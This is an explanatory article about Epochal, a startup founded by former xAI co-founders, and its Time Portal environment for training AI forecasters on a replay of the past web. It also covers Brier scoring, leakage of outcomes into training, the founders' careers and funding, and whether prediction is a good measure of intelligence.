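# Epochal and Time Portal: training AI to predict events by replaying the past web

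## The launch of Epochal and the problem it addresses

Epochal is a startup whose founders want to train artificial intelligence (AI) models to predict events well enough for people to base decisions on the predictions. Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss, three co-founders of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced it on 24 November 2026 and released its first product, Time Portal, the same day. Time Portal lets AI systems browse the web as it was on a chosen past date, so that they can practise forecasting without seeing the outcome (Constantin, 2026, *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*). Zhang has put $100 million of his own money into the company, according to Bloomberg.

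Epochal has released Time Portal, an environment where AI agents can practise forecasting, but it has not yet released a forecaster. The most detailed account of the launch is a Chinese-language article from 量子位 (QbitAI), *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (2026). It reports that the team built Time Portal in 90 days and that Zhang calls it a warm-up project. It adds that Epochal has yet to show how well an agent would forecast after practising there.

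Developers can try a limited test version for free, either by connecting their own software to it or by experimenting on a web page called the Playground. Companies that want the enterprise version have to contact the team. When the 量子位 reporter tried the free version within days of the launch, the reporter found it was open only to users in the United States and hoped other regions would follow.

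According to Constantin, Epochal argues that today's models learn from an internet that already shows how things turned out, whereas people have to make decisions before they know the result. Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l'IA prédictive* (2026) describes this as the difference between knowing about past events and anticipating future ones. A model can fluently explain why a bank failed and still be useless at predicting which bank will fail next, because most of what it read about the first bank was written by people who knew it had failed.

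### How a forecast gets its score

An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine and a command line. An agent asked whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March might look up the bank's last statement, read the latest inflation figures, run a small calculation and return a probability, such as 0.7.

Nobody can score that number until the question resolves. *Resolution* is the settling of a forecasting question once the outcome is known, and it depends on careful wording. A picture of Time Portal's interface in Le Monde Informatique shows a question about whether a computer could beat a chess champion, asked as of 31 December 1995. Less than two months later, IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it lost the match. It won the rematch in May 1997. Whoever writes the question has to say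 whether "beat" means winning a game, which happened in 1996, or a match, which happened in 1997.

*Prediction markets*, such as Kalshi and Polymarket, are exchanges where people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents can be read as a probability of about 0.7. The markets already provide questions with resolution rules for testing AI forecasters, and their prices provide a human benchmark. In *TimeSeek*, Shastri, Mostafa and Lee tested ten leading models on 150 such markets, all overseen by the American derivatives regulator, and collected 15,000 forecasts at five points in the markets' lives. Epochal drew on Kalshi and Polymarket for its own test of Time Portal.

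The usual score for forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 each time, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

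The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the true chance of the event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The expected cost is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster has no control over *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the event's uncertainty, and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. The Brier score is therefore a reasonable training objective, because a model cannot improve its expected score by stating anything other than its best estimate.

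*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster says 0.7 on a hundred separate questions, about seventy of the events should happen. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones, and gets a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.9 on a quarter of the days and 0.1 on the rest, and is right about those rates, is just as well calibrated but gets a better, lower score of 0.09, because the Brier score also rewards the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

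### Waiting for the answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making better-scoring behaviour more likely. It suits computer programming very well because a computer can run tests on each program the model writes and return a score in seconds. The developer can repeat this many thousands of times a day.

If a forecasting question replaces the programming task, the loop stalls until the answer is known. A question asked in March about a November election takes eight months to resolve. Epochal's slogan is "time as the universal verifier", which 量子位 explains by analogy: a mathematics problem has a right answer, code has test cases, and time eventually answers many questions about the world.

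Asking many questions at once gives a developer more scores but not more rounds of correction. A model could answer ten thousand questions in one afternoon, but if they all resolve in three months, the developer has to wait that long for the scores. Testing a corrected model then takes fresh questions and another three months, which limits the developer to four rounds a year. Questions that resolve overnight would allow more rounds, but they would teach the model mainly about tomorrow's temperatures and football results, while the decisions people want help with tend to depend on events further ahead.

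Forecasting also differs from code in how much a single result reveals. A program that fails a sound test is wrong, but a forecast of 0.7 for something that then doesn't happen may have been the best anyone could have made, even though its squared error is 0.49. One outcome is therefore very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Measuring that skill requires an average over a large number of questions, so forecasting needs a great many scores as well as fast ones.

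*Pastcasting* avoids the wait by forecasting questions that have already resolved, using only information from before the outcome. For example, the developer picks a question from 2019, places the agent at a *simulated date* in that year, after which it should see nothing, and scores the answer immediately because the outcome is known. History also provides many questions, including ones that took years to resolve. A forecast of how a war that began in 2003 would stand five years later can be scored immediately, while the same forecast for a current war takes five years to score.

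Faisal (2026), in *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million*, compares this to the way traders backtest a strategy. A trader with a rule, such as buying a share after five straight days of losses, can test it on thirty years of old prices in minutes instead of waiting years to find out whether it pays.

The comparison is a good one, partly because backtesting can go wrong in a well-known way. Suppose the trader tests the rule on prices from 1998 but takes the companies from today's list of large firms. The test then leaves out every firm that went bankrupt in between, so the rule looks far safer than it would have been. Knowledge from after 1998 has accidentally leaked into the test. Such leaks are harder to prevent with web pages than with prices. Each price comes with a date and nobody rewrites it years later, but web publishers rewrite pages, move them, and surround old articles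 with links to new ones.

One safe approach is to let the agent read only a fixed set of old documents. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, a paper on the same problem, argues that such replays lose the realism of actual use, while live tests give slow feedback. It proposes to approximate the web at any chosen past time by filtering out whatever came later. Epochal shares the aim of giving an agent a whole past web to search.

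Taking the web away altogether would deprive forecasters of something they need. Shastri and colleagues ran their models with and without web search and compared them by Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecaster. (If the forecaster scores 0.15 and the reference 0.20, the skill score is 0.25.) When they pooled each model's forecasts, search raised every model's skill score by between 0.14 and 0.59, though it made some models' forecasts worse at some stages. Still, agents will seldom have to forecast without search, so it makes sense to train them with it.

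### Two ways for the answer to leak in

Suppose someone in 2026 asks an agent to forecast the 2008 financial crisis. The simulated date is 1 September 2008, and the question is whether a large American investment bank will file for bankruptcy before the end of the year. Lehman Brothers filed on 15 September.

An agent with an ordinary search engine can type in a few words about investment banks and bankruptcy and learn that Lehman failed. This is *search leakage*, in which later information reaches the agent through its tools. Even a newspaper story from August 2008 can reveal the outcome if the publisher has since added links beside it to the paper's coverage of the collapse. 量子位 reports that when Epochal gave agents today's web and asked them questions that had already resolved, their error fell almost to zero because they could look up the answers.

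Even without a search engine or any other tool, the agent still has information about Lehman, because its model was trained on a great deal of text about the crisis written after 2008. Later information that a model holds from its training data is called *memory leakage*, and restricting which pages the agent can open doesn't remove it. It can affect a prediction even if the agent doesn't recall the filing outright. For example, the agent may give more weight to the pessimists of August 2008 than to the optimists, because its model was trained on thousands of later articles showing that the pessimists were right.

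Telling the model to pretend that it is 2008 is a weak defence. People are bad at ignoring what they know, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model to do it reliably. Traders have a similar problem. Someone who designs a trading rule in 2026 remembers 2008, and a rule that sells bank shares in the summer of that year will backtest well even if the price data are clean.

Either leak can invalidate the score. An agent that knows about Lehman and answers 0.97 gets a Brier score of 0.0009. An analyst who weighed the evidence on the actual 1 September 2008 might have said 0.1 and scored 0.81, which is much worse, yet the analyst may well be the better forecaster. In a test, this makes the agent look better than it is. In training it does more harm, because reinforcement learning makes whatever earned the good score more likely. Here that was looking up or remembering the answer, which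 doesn't help with a question about next year.

A developer can prevent search leakage for any date, given a good enough record of what was online at the time, but memory leakage depends on the model. According to 量子位, Epochal's archive covers 1996 to 2026. Recent web text used to train a model covers the outcomes of most of the famous events in those thirty years, but contains much less about whether the incumbent won a provincial by-election in 2011. Obscure questions are therefore probably safer than well-known ones, though nobody can be sure about a particular question without checking what the model has memorized.

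Time Portal addresses search leakage by giving the agent search results, web pages and a working computer that all match the simulated date. It does not address memory leakage, which has other remedies, such as asking only about events after the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

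## The founders, the staff and the money

Epochal needs people who can train models as well as people who can build an archive, because restoring old web pages doesn't change what a model already remembers. Its founders had worked together at xAI since xAI began. When Musk unveiled xAI in July 2023, Fortune (2023) counted twelve men on the founding team, including Musk, and reported that most had worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind.

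### Three careers before Epochal

Zhang, Epochal's chief executive, earned his first degree at Zhejiang University in China and moved to the University of Toronto in 2017 for a master's and a doctorate. 量子位 reports that he also interned at Microsoft Research Asia, Google Brain and DeepMind. When he graduated in 2023, he told Goldberg in *New PhD graduate Guodong Zhang hopes to lead the next generation* that he had worked on neural networks that train fast, handle new data well and estimate their own uncertainty accurately.

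The work on fast training concerns how many chips are worth paying for when training a network. A network learns in small steps. At each step the computer measures the network's errors on a batch of examples and adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. A bigger batch makes the adjustment more reliable, and many chips can share the work, but beyond a certain size the extra examples help little. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) studied what determines that size, using large experiments and the noisy quadratic model, a deliberately simple picture of training.

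In this model each weight has a best value, and the error grows with the square of the weight's distance *x* from it. Let *h* be the steepness of that error curve, *α* the step size, *B* the batch size and *c*/*B* the variance of the noise in the measurement. One step turns the average of *x*² into

(1 − *αh*)² × (average of *x*²) + *α*²*c*/*B*.

Doubling the batch halves the second term, the error caused by noise, and leaves the first unchanged. Once the noise is small, a bigger batch mostly wastes computation. Some training methods, such as Adam and K-FAC, adapt the step to the steepness in each direction, so the first term shrinks faster and noise limits progress sooner. In the experiments, these methods kept benefiting from larger batches well after a plainer method had stopped doing so. Zhang told Goldberg that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had all used the noisy quadratic work in training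 their latest models.

His research on uncertainty looks closer to Epochal's business. Zhang's University of Toronto page lists several papers on Bayesian deep learning. A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, so its predictions vary more where the training data don't settle the answer. Zhang also told Goldberg that he had investigated whether networks can be aware of gaps in their own knowledge.

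*xAI 三杰造了台「互联网时光机」*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), links this research directly to Epochal. The connection is real but fairly loose. A good forecaster has to know how unsure to be, but Zhang's 2018 and 2019 papers dealt with networks far smaller than today's language models, and none of the papers on his page is about forecasting world events.

His job at xAI probably matters more. According to 量子位, Zhang led the pretraining of Grok, xAI's family of language models. *Pretraining* is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. 雷峰网 also credits him with leading Grok's post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. It says he led two products as well, the programming tool Grok Code and the image generator Grok Imagine. *xAI三名元老创办Epochal押注AI预测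 称“超人类水平的预测将重塑几乎所有行业* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网), also says he led Grok Code, and adds that he reported directly to Musk. The coding work is relevant because Epochal wants forecasting to have the quick feedback that programming already gives.

Dai is known for his published research. He studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2020 and then joined Google Brain. His two best-known papers, Transformer-XL and XLNet, date from 2019. He worked on both with Yang Zhilin, who later founded the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory* (2020) cites Transformer-XL with Dai as the first of seven authors.

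Transformer-XL is designed to handle long texts. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, compares the words of a passage with one another, so doubling a passage's length roughly quadruples the computation. Developers therefore used to cut texts into segments of fixed length, and the network lost each segment when it moved on to the next. *Efficient Transformers* (2020) explains that Transformer-XL keeps its internal results from the previous segment and uses them to process the next one. It also tracks how far apart two words are instead of numbering each word's place in its segment. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) reports that Transformer-XL could learn connections between words 80% further apart than recurrent networks can, an older design that reads one word at a time, and 450% further apart than an ordinary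 transformer can.

XLNet uses both techniques but changes the training task. Most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, but XLNet predicts the words of a sentence in many different orders, so it learns to use the context on both sides. For a time it outperformed BERT, then Google's leading language model, on several tasks.

Dai's experience with long texts is useful to a forecasting company because an agent that has opened forty news stories before giving a probability needs to keep track of all of them. But this is hardly an advantage that competitors lack, since both papers are seven years old and current models handle much longer texts by other means. 量子位 describes what Zhang and Kroiss did at xAI but doesn't specify a job for Dai.

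Kroiss came from DeepMind, where he helped build AlphaStar, an AI system that reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II. In this strategy game, players run an economy and an army in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. The result comes at the end of the match, so reinforcement learning training has to identify which of thousands of earlier moves contributed to it. A forecasting agent has a smaller version of the same problem, because it may run dozens of searches but only its final probability gets a score. AlphaStar's developers could generate as many new matches as their computers could run, but forecasting agents have only one history to train on.

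At xAI, Kroiss was responsible for pretraining infrastructure, which involved keeping thousands of chips working on one training run and recovering when some failed. He also worked with Zhang on coding models. Of the three founders, he has the experience that best fits what Epochal has released so far, because Time Portal is a large engineering system and contains no new model.

Most of these descriptions of the founders' jobs at xAI come from launch coverage, which tends to be generous. The papers are easier to check, but neither they nor the coverage separate one person's contribution from the work of a large team. Outsiders can't test 雷峰网's description of Zhang as one of the chief designers of Grok's pretraining, for example.

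### Leaving xAI

By the start of 2026 xAI had lost several co-founders. Christian Szegedy, a former Google researcher, left in February 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of Lyme disease and became an informal adviser, according to DoNews' *xAI*, a dated list of Chinese headlines about the company.

In early February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced that it was merging with xAI, at a combined value of $1.25 trillion. About a week later two more co-founders resigned, which meant that half the founding team had left. Tony Wu, who had led the reasoning team, announced his exit on 9 February. Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, followed the next day, as Fortune (2026) reported. Ba thanked Musk and wrote that he would "continue to stay close as a friend of the team". The Next Web says his departure reportedly came amid tensions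 over demands to improve the models' performance.

Musk then reorganised the company. DoNews reported on 12 February that he had divided it into four teams: one for Grok, one for coding, one for image generation, called Imagine, and one called Macrohard, which was to use AI to simulate a whole company. Zhang moved to Imagine, and Kroiss took charge of coding models and machine-learning infrastructure. Another co-founder, Toby Pohlen, left at the end of the month.

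Zhang stayed for about a month under the new arrangement. On 12 March he announced that he had left, and on the same day Musk wrote on X that "xAI was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) adds that Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, left too. Dai left the same week. News of Kroiss's exit came by 26 March, and the only remaining co-founder besides Musk had left by the end of the month. In May Musk dissolved xAI as a separate company and renamed it SpaceXAI.

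Musk's remark is unflattering to Epochal's founders, since Zhang and Kroiss had run much of the pretraining that he said he was rebuilding. But it is weak evidence about the quality of their work, because he was explaining a wave of resignations at the time and had an obvious reason to blame what had been built before. The timing doesn't establish why the three left. They went soon after a merger, a reorganisation and the loss of several close colleagues, any of which might have been reason enough to leave.

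### The first recruits

Epochal has named two other members of its core team, both of whom worked at xAI. Frank Luan led the data scaling team there. Alex Bocharov (spelled "Bocharoff" by 量子位) is an experienced machine-learning engineer who also worked at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Luan's experience with large amounts of training data suits a company whose first task was to assemble a trillion web pages, and someone from Cloudflare will know a good deal about how websites respond to automated visitors.

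The company also says it has recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Russian newspaper Kommersant repeats this from Bloomberg in *Выходцы из xAI Илона Маска запустили ИИ-стартап для предсказания будущего* (2026), and 东方财富网 lists the same employers. Neither report gives the recruits' names, number or job titles, so it is unclear whether they have experience the founders may need, such as running reinforcement learning at OpenAI, or much less, such as a summer internship there.

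All five people whose names are public come from xAI. They know each other's habits and can start quickly, which may help explain how they built Time Portal in three months. Their shared background also means they have more experience with building general-purpose models than with forecasting. In the launch statement, Zhang describes the team's members as engineers, researchers and product developers, and says that a small team with a single aim can change the world.

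### What $100 million buys

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Zhang is personally investing $100 million. An Epochal representative declined to comment on funding, according to *ШІ зазирне у минуле інтернету, щоб передбачати майбутнє* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that relays Bloomberg's report.

Reports differ on whether Zhang has already paid the money. InternetUA writes that he is investing it, Коммерсантъ and Le Monde Informatique that he has invested it, Constantin that he "has put in" the sum, and 东方财富网 that he will invest it. None of them mentions a signed pledge, a payment schedule or the share of the company he receives in return. The safest reading is that Zhang has committed $100 million, but that how much of it Epochal has received is unknown.

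No other investor is publicly known, although a private company can have backers it doesn't announce. If Zhang is the only one, he has unusual freedom to spend years on research before showing a product. But it would also mean that no outside investor has examined the plan and chosen to fund it, so the size of the sum is evidence only of Zhang's own confidence.

Other people who left xAI have also started or joined new companies. Yuchen He and Eric Zelikman helped found Humans&, an AI research laboratory. Ying Sheng co-founded RadixArk, where she is chief executive, and helped start SGLang, open-source software for running language models efficiently. She congratulated her former colleagues on Epochal's launch and said that the first step towards predicting the future is accurate, timestamped data.

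The largest sum went to River AI, which Igor Babuschkin, xAI's former chief engineer, started with former employees of xAI and Tesla to work on personalised AI. It raised $1.1 billion in August 2026, eleven times what Zhang is reportedly investing in Epochal.

Renting a high-end AI chip costs a few dollars an hour, depending on the chip and the length of the contract. At $3 an hour, Epochal's $100 million would rent about 3,800 chips day and night for a year, and River AI's $1.1 billion would rent about 42,000. At $2 an hour Epochal could afford about 5,700 chips for the year, and at $5 about 2,300. The largest clusters are much bigger. DoNews reported in May that SpaceX and Anthropic had agreed to share the computing power of more than 220,000 chips. At $3 an hour, Epochal's $100 million would rent that many for about six days.

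The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours. Epochal could pay for about twelve such runs, or 33 million chip-hours, if it spent nothing on anything else. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments that came before the final run, and the strongest models of late 2026 take far more computing than V3 did.

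If Epochal employs thirty people at an average cost of $1 million a year each, which is plausible for researchers whom the leading laboratories would like to hire, it will spend $60 million on staff over two years. That leaves $40 million for everything else, including storing the archive and constantly collecting new pages for it.

Even so, the remaining money could pay for a lot of practice if Epochal started from a model that someone else had pretrained and published. If Epochal spent $20 million on practice forecasts, and each cost 50 cents including its searches and its share of the training, it could make 40 million attempts, or sixteen at each of 2.5 million questions. On those assumptions, it would probably run out of well-worded questions before it ran out of money. The 50 cents is a guess, but even at $5 an attempt, the same budget would cover sixteen attempts at each of 250,000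 questions.

The reported sum looks ample for turning an existing model into a better forecaster but thin for building a leading model from scratch. According to 东方财富网, Epochal's stated plan is to develop a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world, to help people make decisions. If Zhang's team intends to pretrain that model itself, it will almost certainly need other investors or many companies willing to pay for Time Portal.

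## The claim that prediction is the best measure of intelligence

The Epochal team considers prediction the best standard for judging whether an AI is truly intelligent, according to 雷峰网, and this view underlies its plan for a frontier model. In its launch statement, the team also makes the commercial argument that superhuman prediction will reshape almost every industry, because every decision is essentially a prediction. 林 (2026) quotes the statement in Chinese in *前xAI創始成員成立新創 推「時光入口」助AI模擬歷史預測未來*.

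The argument starts from the founders' view, as 量子位 reports it, that today's AI has read almost everything and lived through almost nothing. People gain judgement by a harder route: they commit themselves on incomplete information, reality proves them wrong, and they correct themselves. An AI could learn the same way if something marked its judgements, and Epochal's slogan, "time as the universal verifier", gives that job to time. On this view prediction is both the best test of a model and its best teacher, so Epochal wants AI to relive tens of millions of yesterdays. (Thirty years contain only about 11,000 days, so that figure must count many visits to each.)

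The word "universal" is too strong. We can find out whether a bank fails by December by waiting, but waiting will never show whether Lehman would have survived with a government rescue, or whether a rescue would have been fair. Decisions also can't be reduced entirely to predictions we can check. A homeowner who puts the chance of a flood at 2% still has to weigh the price of insurance against how badly a flood would hurt them. A general choosing between two routes needs a forecast for each, but can check only the forecast for the route he takes.

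The theory behind this claim is about sixty years old. In 2025, when all three founders still worked at xAI, Musk said that "the ability to predict the future is the best measure of intelligence" while promoting the performance of the company's Grok 4 on a forecasting benchmark called FutureX. The quotation comes from *foresight is not intelligence* (2025), a summary of a blog post that criticises him for saying it. Academics have made similar claims. In the University of Chicago's *breaking new ground in machine learning and ai*, the computer scientist Haifeng Xu presents Prophet Arena, his team's forecasting benchmark, as a way to measure how intelligent language models are.

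### Prediction as compression

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a general method for prediction, now known as Solomonoff induction. It represents the observations so far as a string of 0s and 1s and considers every computer program whose output begins with that string. Each program is a hypothesis about what is producing the data. A program *n* bits long has weight 2^(−*n*), so every extra bit halves its weight. The method predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote among the programs. After 01010101, for example, a very short program prints "01" for ever. A program that prints those eight symbols and then switches to all 1s has to be longer, so it has less weight, and the vote strongly favours another 0.

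In the long run, Solomonoff's predictor does almost as well as someone who knew from the start what process produced the data, provided a program can calculate that process's probabilities. If the program is *K* bits long, the expected squared gaps between the predictor's forecasts and the true probabilities add up to at most (*K* × ln 2)/2 over an endless sequence, apart from a fixed constant. For a 1,000-bit program that is about 347, so the average gap over the first million forecasts is below 0.0004. This squared gap is the (*q* − *p*)² term in the Brier score, which is the part a forecaster can control.

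No computer can carry out the recipe, because there is no general way to find out what every program will eventually print. The recipe matters because it links good prediction to short description. The length of the shortest program that produces some data is called the data's *Kolmogorov complexity*, after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Finding a short program that produces the data means compressing it.

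The link also works in the other direction, because any forecaster can serve as a compressor. An outcome to which the forecaster gave probability *p* costs −log₂(*p*) bits to encode. An outcome with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, one with probability 0.7 costs 0.51, and one with probability 0.01 costs 6.6. Likely outcomes get short codes and surprises get long ones. (A technique called arithmetic coding handles the fractions by encoding many outcomes together.)

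Suppose someone wants to store the answers to 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions, each with a true 0.7 chance of a yes. Writing a 1 or a 0 for each takes 1,000 bits. A code built on a forecast of 0.7 uses 0.51 bits for each yes and 1.74 for each no, or about 881 bits in total on average. A code built on an overconfident forecast of 0.9 needs about 1,103 bits, more than with no forecast. The best forecast gives the shortest file, and nobody can get below 881 bits on average without knowing more about the individual questions.

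Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, turned this idea into a contest in 2006. The Hutter Prize pays for compressing a fixed extract of Wikipedia, now a billion bytes long, and counts the size of the decompression program so that nobody can hide the text inside it. By late 2024 the best entry had shrunk the extract to about 111 million bytes. Hutter reasons that a program that encodes some grammar and some facts about the world can predict the next letter more accurately, and so needs fewer bits to store the text. The blog essay *Solomonoff's Treasure* traces the slogan "compression is intelligence" to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Hutter, and dates an early form of the idea at OpenAI to 2016.

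Developers pretrain language models with the same arithmetic. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. Over a whole text, the penalties add up to the length of the compressed file. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues compressed files with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text. It reduced patches of photographs to 43% of their original size and speech recordings to 16%, better than PNG and FLAC, the standard formats designed for images and sound. Those percentages don't count the size of the model, which is far larger than the files it compressed.

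There is also evidence that language models that compress text better are more capable in general. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared about thirty language models on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits per character to encode text scored higher, and the correlation between bits per character and score was about −0.95.

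These results support Epochal less than they seem to, because they concern the prediction of text. Next-word prediction follows the order of words on a page, which may differ from the order of events. A model training on an article from October 2008 processes the headline about Lehman's collapse before it predicts the explanation. Developers also shuffle their documents, so a history of the crisis may come up in training before an optimistic annual report from 2007. Epochal can therefore accept the whole tradition from Solomonoff onwards and still argue that current models have had the wrong kind of practice. That argument is sensible, but it means the success of next-word prediction doesn't establish that practice at predicting events will make a model more intelligent, so researchers have to test that separately.

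### Achieving goals and learning new skills

Hutter himself did not define intelligence as prediction. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where *π* is the agent, the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate, *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program for that environment, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. Simple environments count for more, with the same weights that Solomonoff gave to simple hypotheses.

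Forecasting is one kind of environment in this sum. The agent sees some events, states a probability and receives a reward that depends on its score, but its forecast doesn't affect what happens next. In most other environments, the agent's actions do affect what happens. For example, an agent might be in a room with ten unlabelled switches, one of which opens the door. If it only watches, it will learn nothing, however good it is at finding patterns, because nothing happens until it presses a switch. *Foresight is not intelligence* makes a similar objection to Musk's claim, using the example of a weather oracle that forecasts perfectly and never acts.

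A defender of Epochal could reply that prediction is the hardest part even here. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI combines Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing the action with the highest expected reward, and the rule is much simpler to write down. But AIXI has to predict what will follow from its own actions. An archive of the web contains the consequences of what other people did, and an agent reading it can't act and observe the results. Practice on the archive may teach it a good deal about how banks behave but much less about how a bank would respond to its advice.

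The Legg and Hutter measure can't be calculated, because it covers infinitely many environments and depends on *K*, which, like Solomonoff's recipe, can't be computed. Anyone who wants to compare two models now needs a stand-in. Forecasting is a reasonable candidate, because a Brier score can be calculated in a spreadsheet.

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, raised a more fundamental objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at any single task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can achieve it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player but do nothing else. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles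 with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

Suppose two forecasters both average a Brier score of 0.15 on the same new questions. One learned from 500 resolved questions, about as many as a keen human forecaster might answer in a few years. The other learned from 40 million practice attempts, the number Epochal might get for $20 million. Their forecasts are equally useful to a customer, but by Chollet's definition the first forecaster is much more intelligent.

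This exposes a conflict between the two halves of Epochal's thesis, using forecasting to train models and using it to measure their intelligence. The more a developer trains a model on forecasting, the weaker a good forecasting score becomes as evidence of general intelligence. The best reply is that new kinds of events keep happening, and a model that forecasts well on a type of crisis absent from its training must be generalising to some extent. But question writers can't control how new the events are, whereas Chollet designed his puzzles so that nobody could rely on having practised them.

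### What a forecasting score leaves out

Some events are too close to chance for intelligence to help much in predicting them. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to the size of the disks. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more finely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Intelligence might still help to predict how many of 10,000 balls end up on the left.

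Two forecasters who answer the same questions face the same luck, so chance alone doesn't make comparing them unfair, but it does mean the comparison takes many questions. Suppose every event has a true chance of 0.7, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while the other says 0.6. The first is better by 0.01 per question on average, but on any single question the gap is either 0.07 in the first forecaster's favour or 0.13 in the second's. The expected advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. A worse problem is that nobody knows the true chance of a war or an election result. If a model stops improving, its developer can't easily tell whether events can't be predicted any better or the model has reached its own limit.

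A high score also doesn't require anything like general reasoning. 雷峰网 cites specialised models such as Nixtla's TimeGPT and Google's TimesFM, which find regular patterns in series of numbers and are very accurate on sales or electricity demand. Such a model can't read a newspaper, but it may well predict tomorrow's electricity demand better than a general-purpose agent that can. According to 雷峰网, these models work only in stable settings, and a war or a new policy can make the old patterns useless. Epochal could therefore ask for good forecasts across many subjects, including those where old patterns break down. I find nothing wrong with that as a test, but it would depend largely on breadth, which Legg and Hutter had already built into their definition.

 

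A forecaster's score also depends on which questions they answer. A forecaster who answers only questions about events with a 5% chance, and knows that chance, averages 0.0475, while an equally well-informed forecaster who answers only toss-ups averages 0.25. Rankings can also depend on how many predictions a person makes. In *The Prediction Archive*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) reports that a public database of that name ranked him first among the world's individual predictors. Bryan Caplan had been more accurate but had made fewer predictions, and Tyler Cowen had made more but was somewhat less accurate. The database uses the Wilson score, which lowers a success rate based on few cases. In its usual form, 9 correct predictions out of 10 score about 0.60, while 80 out of 100 score about 0.71. Tabarrok also warns that some statements the database's AI counts as predictions seem to be about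 events that were current at the time.

Giving every model the same questions removes the worst of this problem, but someone still has to decide how many should be about football and how many about wars. If a model is excellent on one and poor on the other, its score will depend on that decision.

Finally, much intellectual work isn't forecasting. I. J. Good's 1964 definition of an ultraintelligent machine, quoted by jefftk (2026) in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, covers all the intellectual activities of any person, and Good included the design of machines among them. One can turn a design into a forecast by asking whether a bridge will stand for fifty years, or a theorem into one by asking whether someone will prove it by 2030. But a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, while an engineer has to find a workable design among countless bad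 ones. Similarly, assigning a probability of 0.99 to a theorem doesn't prove it. Checking a proof also doesn't require waiting for future events, since a computer can do it the same day.

Diagnosis is another example, which Recht (2026) distinguishes from forecasting in *The Reverent in the Right*. He does so to defend critics of the AI industry, whose warnings he sees as diagnoses of how power works there. A doctor who correctly identifies the cause of a cough shows intelligence even if the patient would have recovered anyway. Another doctor who predicted the recovery because most coughs clear up would get an excellent Brier score without knowing the cause.

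### Questions about events still to come

The claim that prediction is the *best* measure of intelligence fails because it leaves out action, efficient learning and most creative work, and attempts to fix it use parts of the rival definitions. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that forecasting is a useful measure, with answers that are unusually hard to memorise when the events haven't happened yet.

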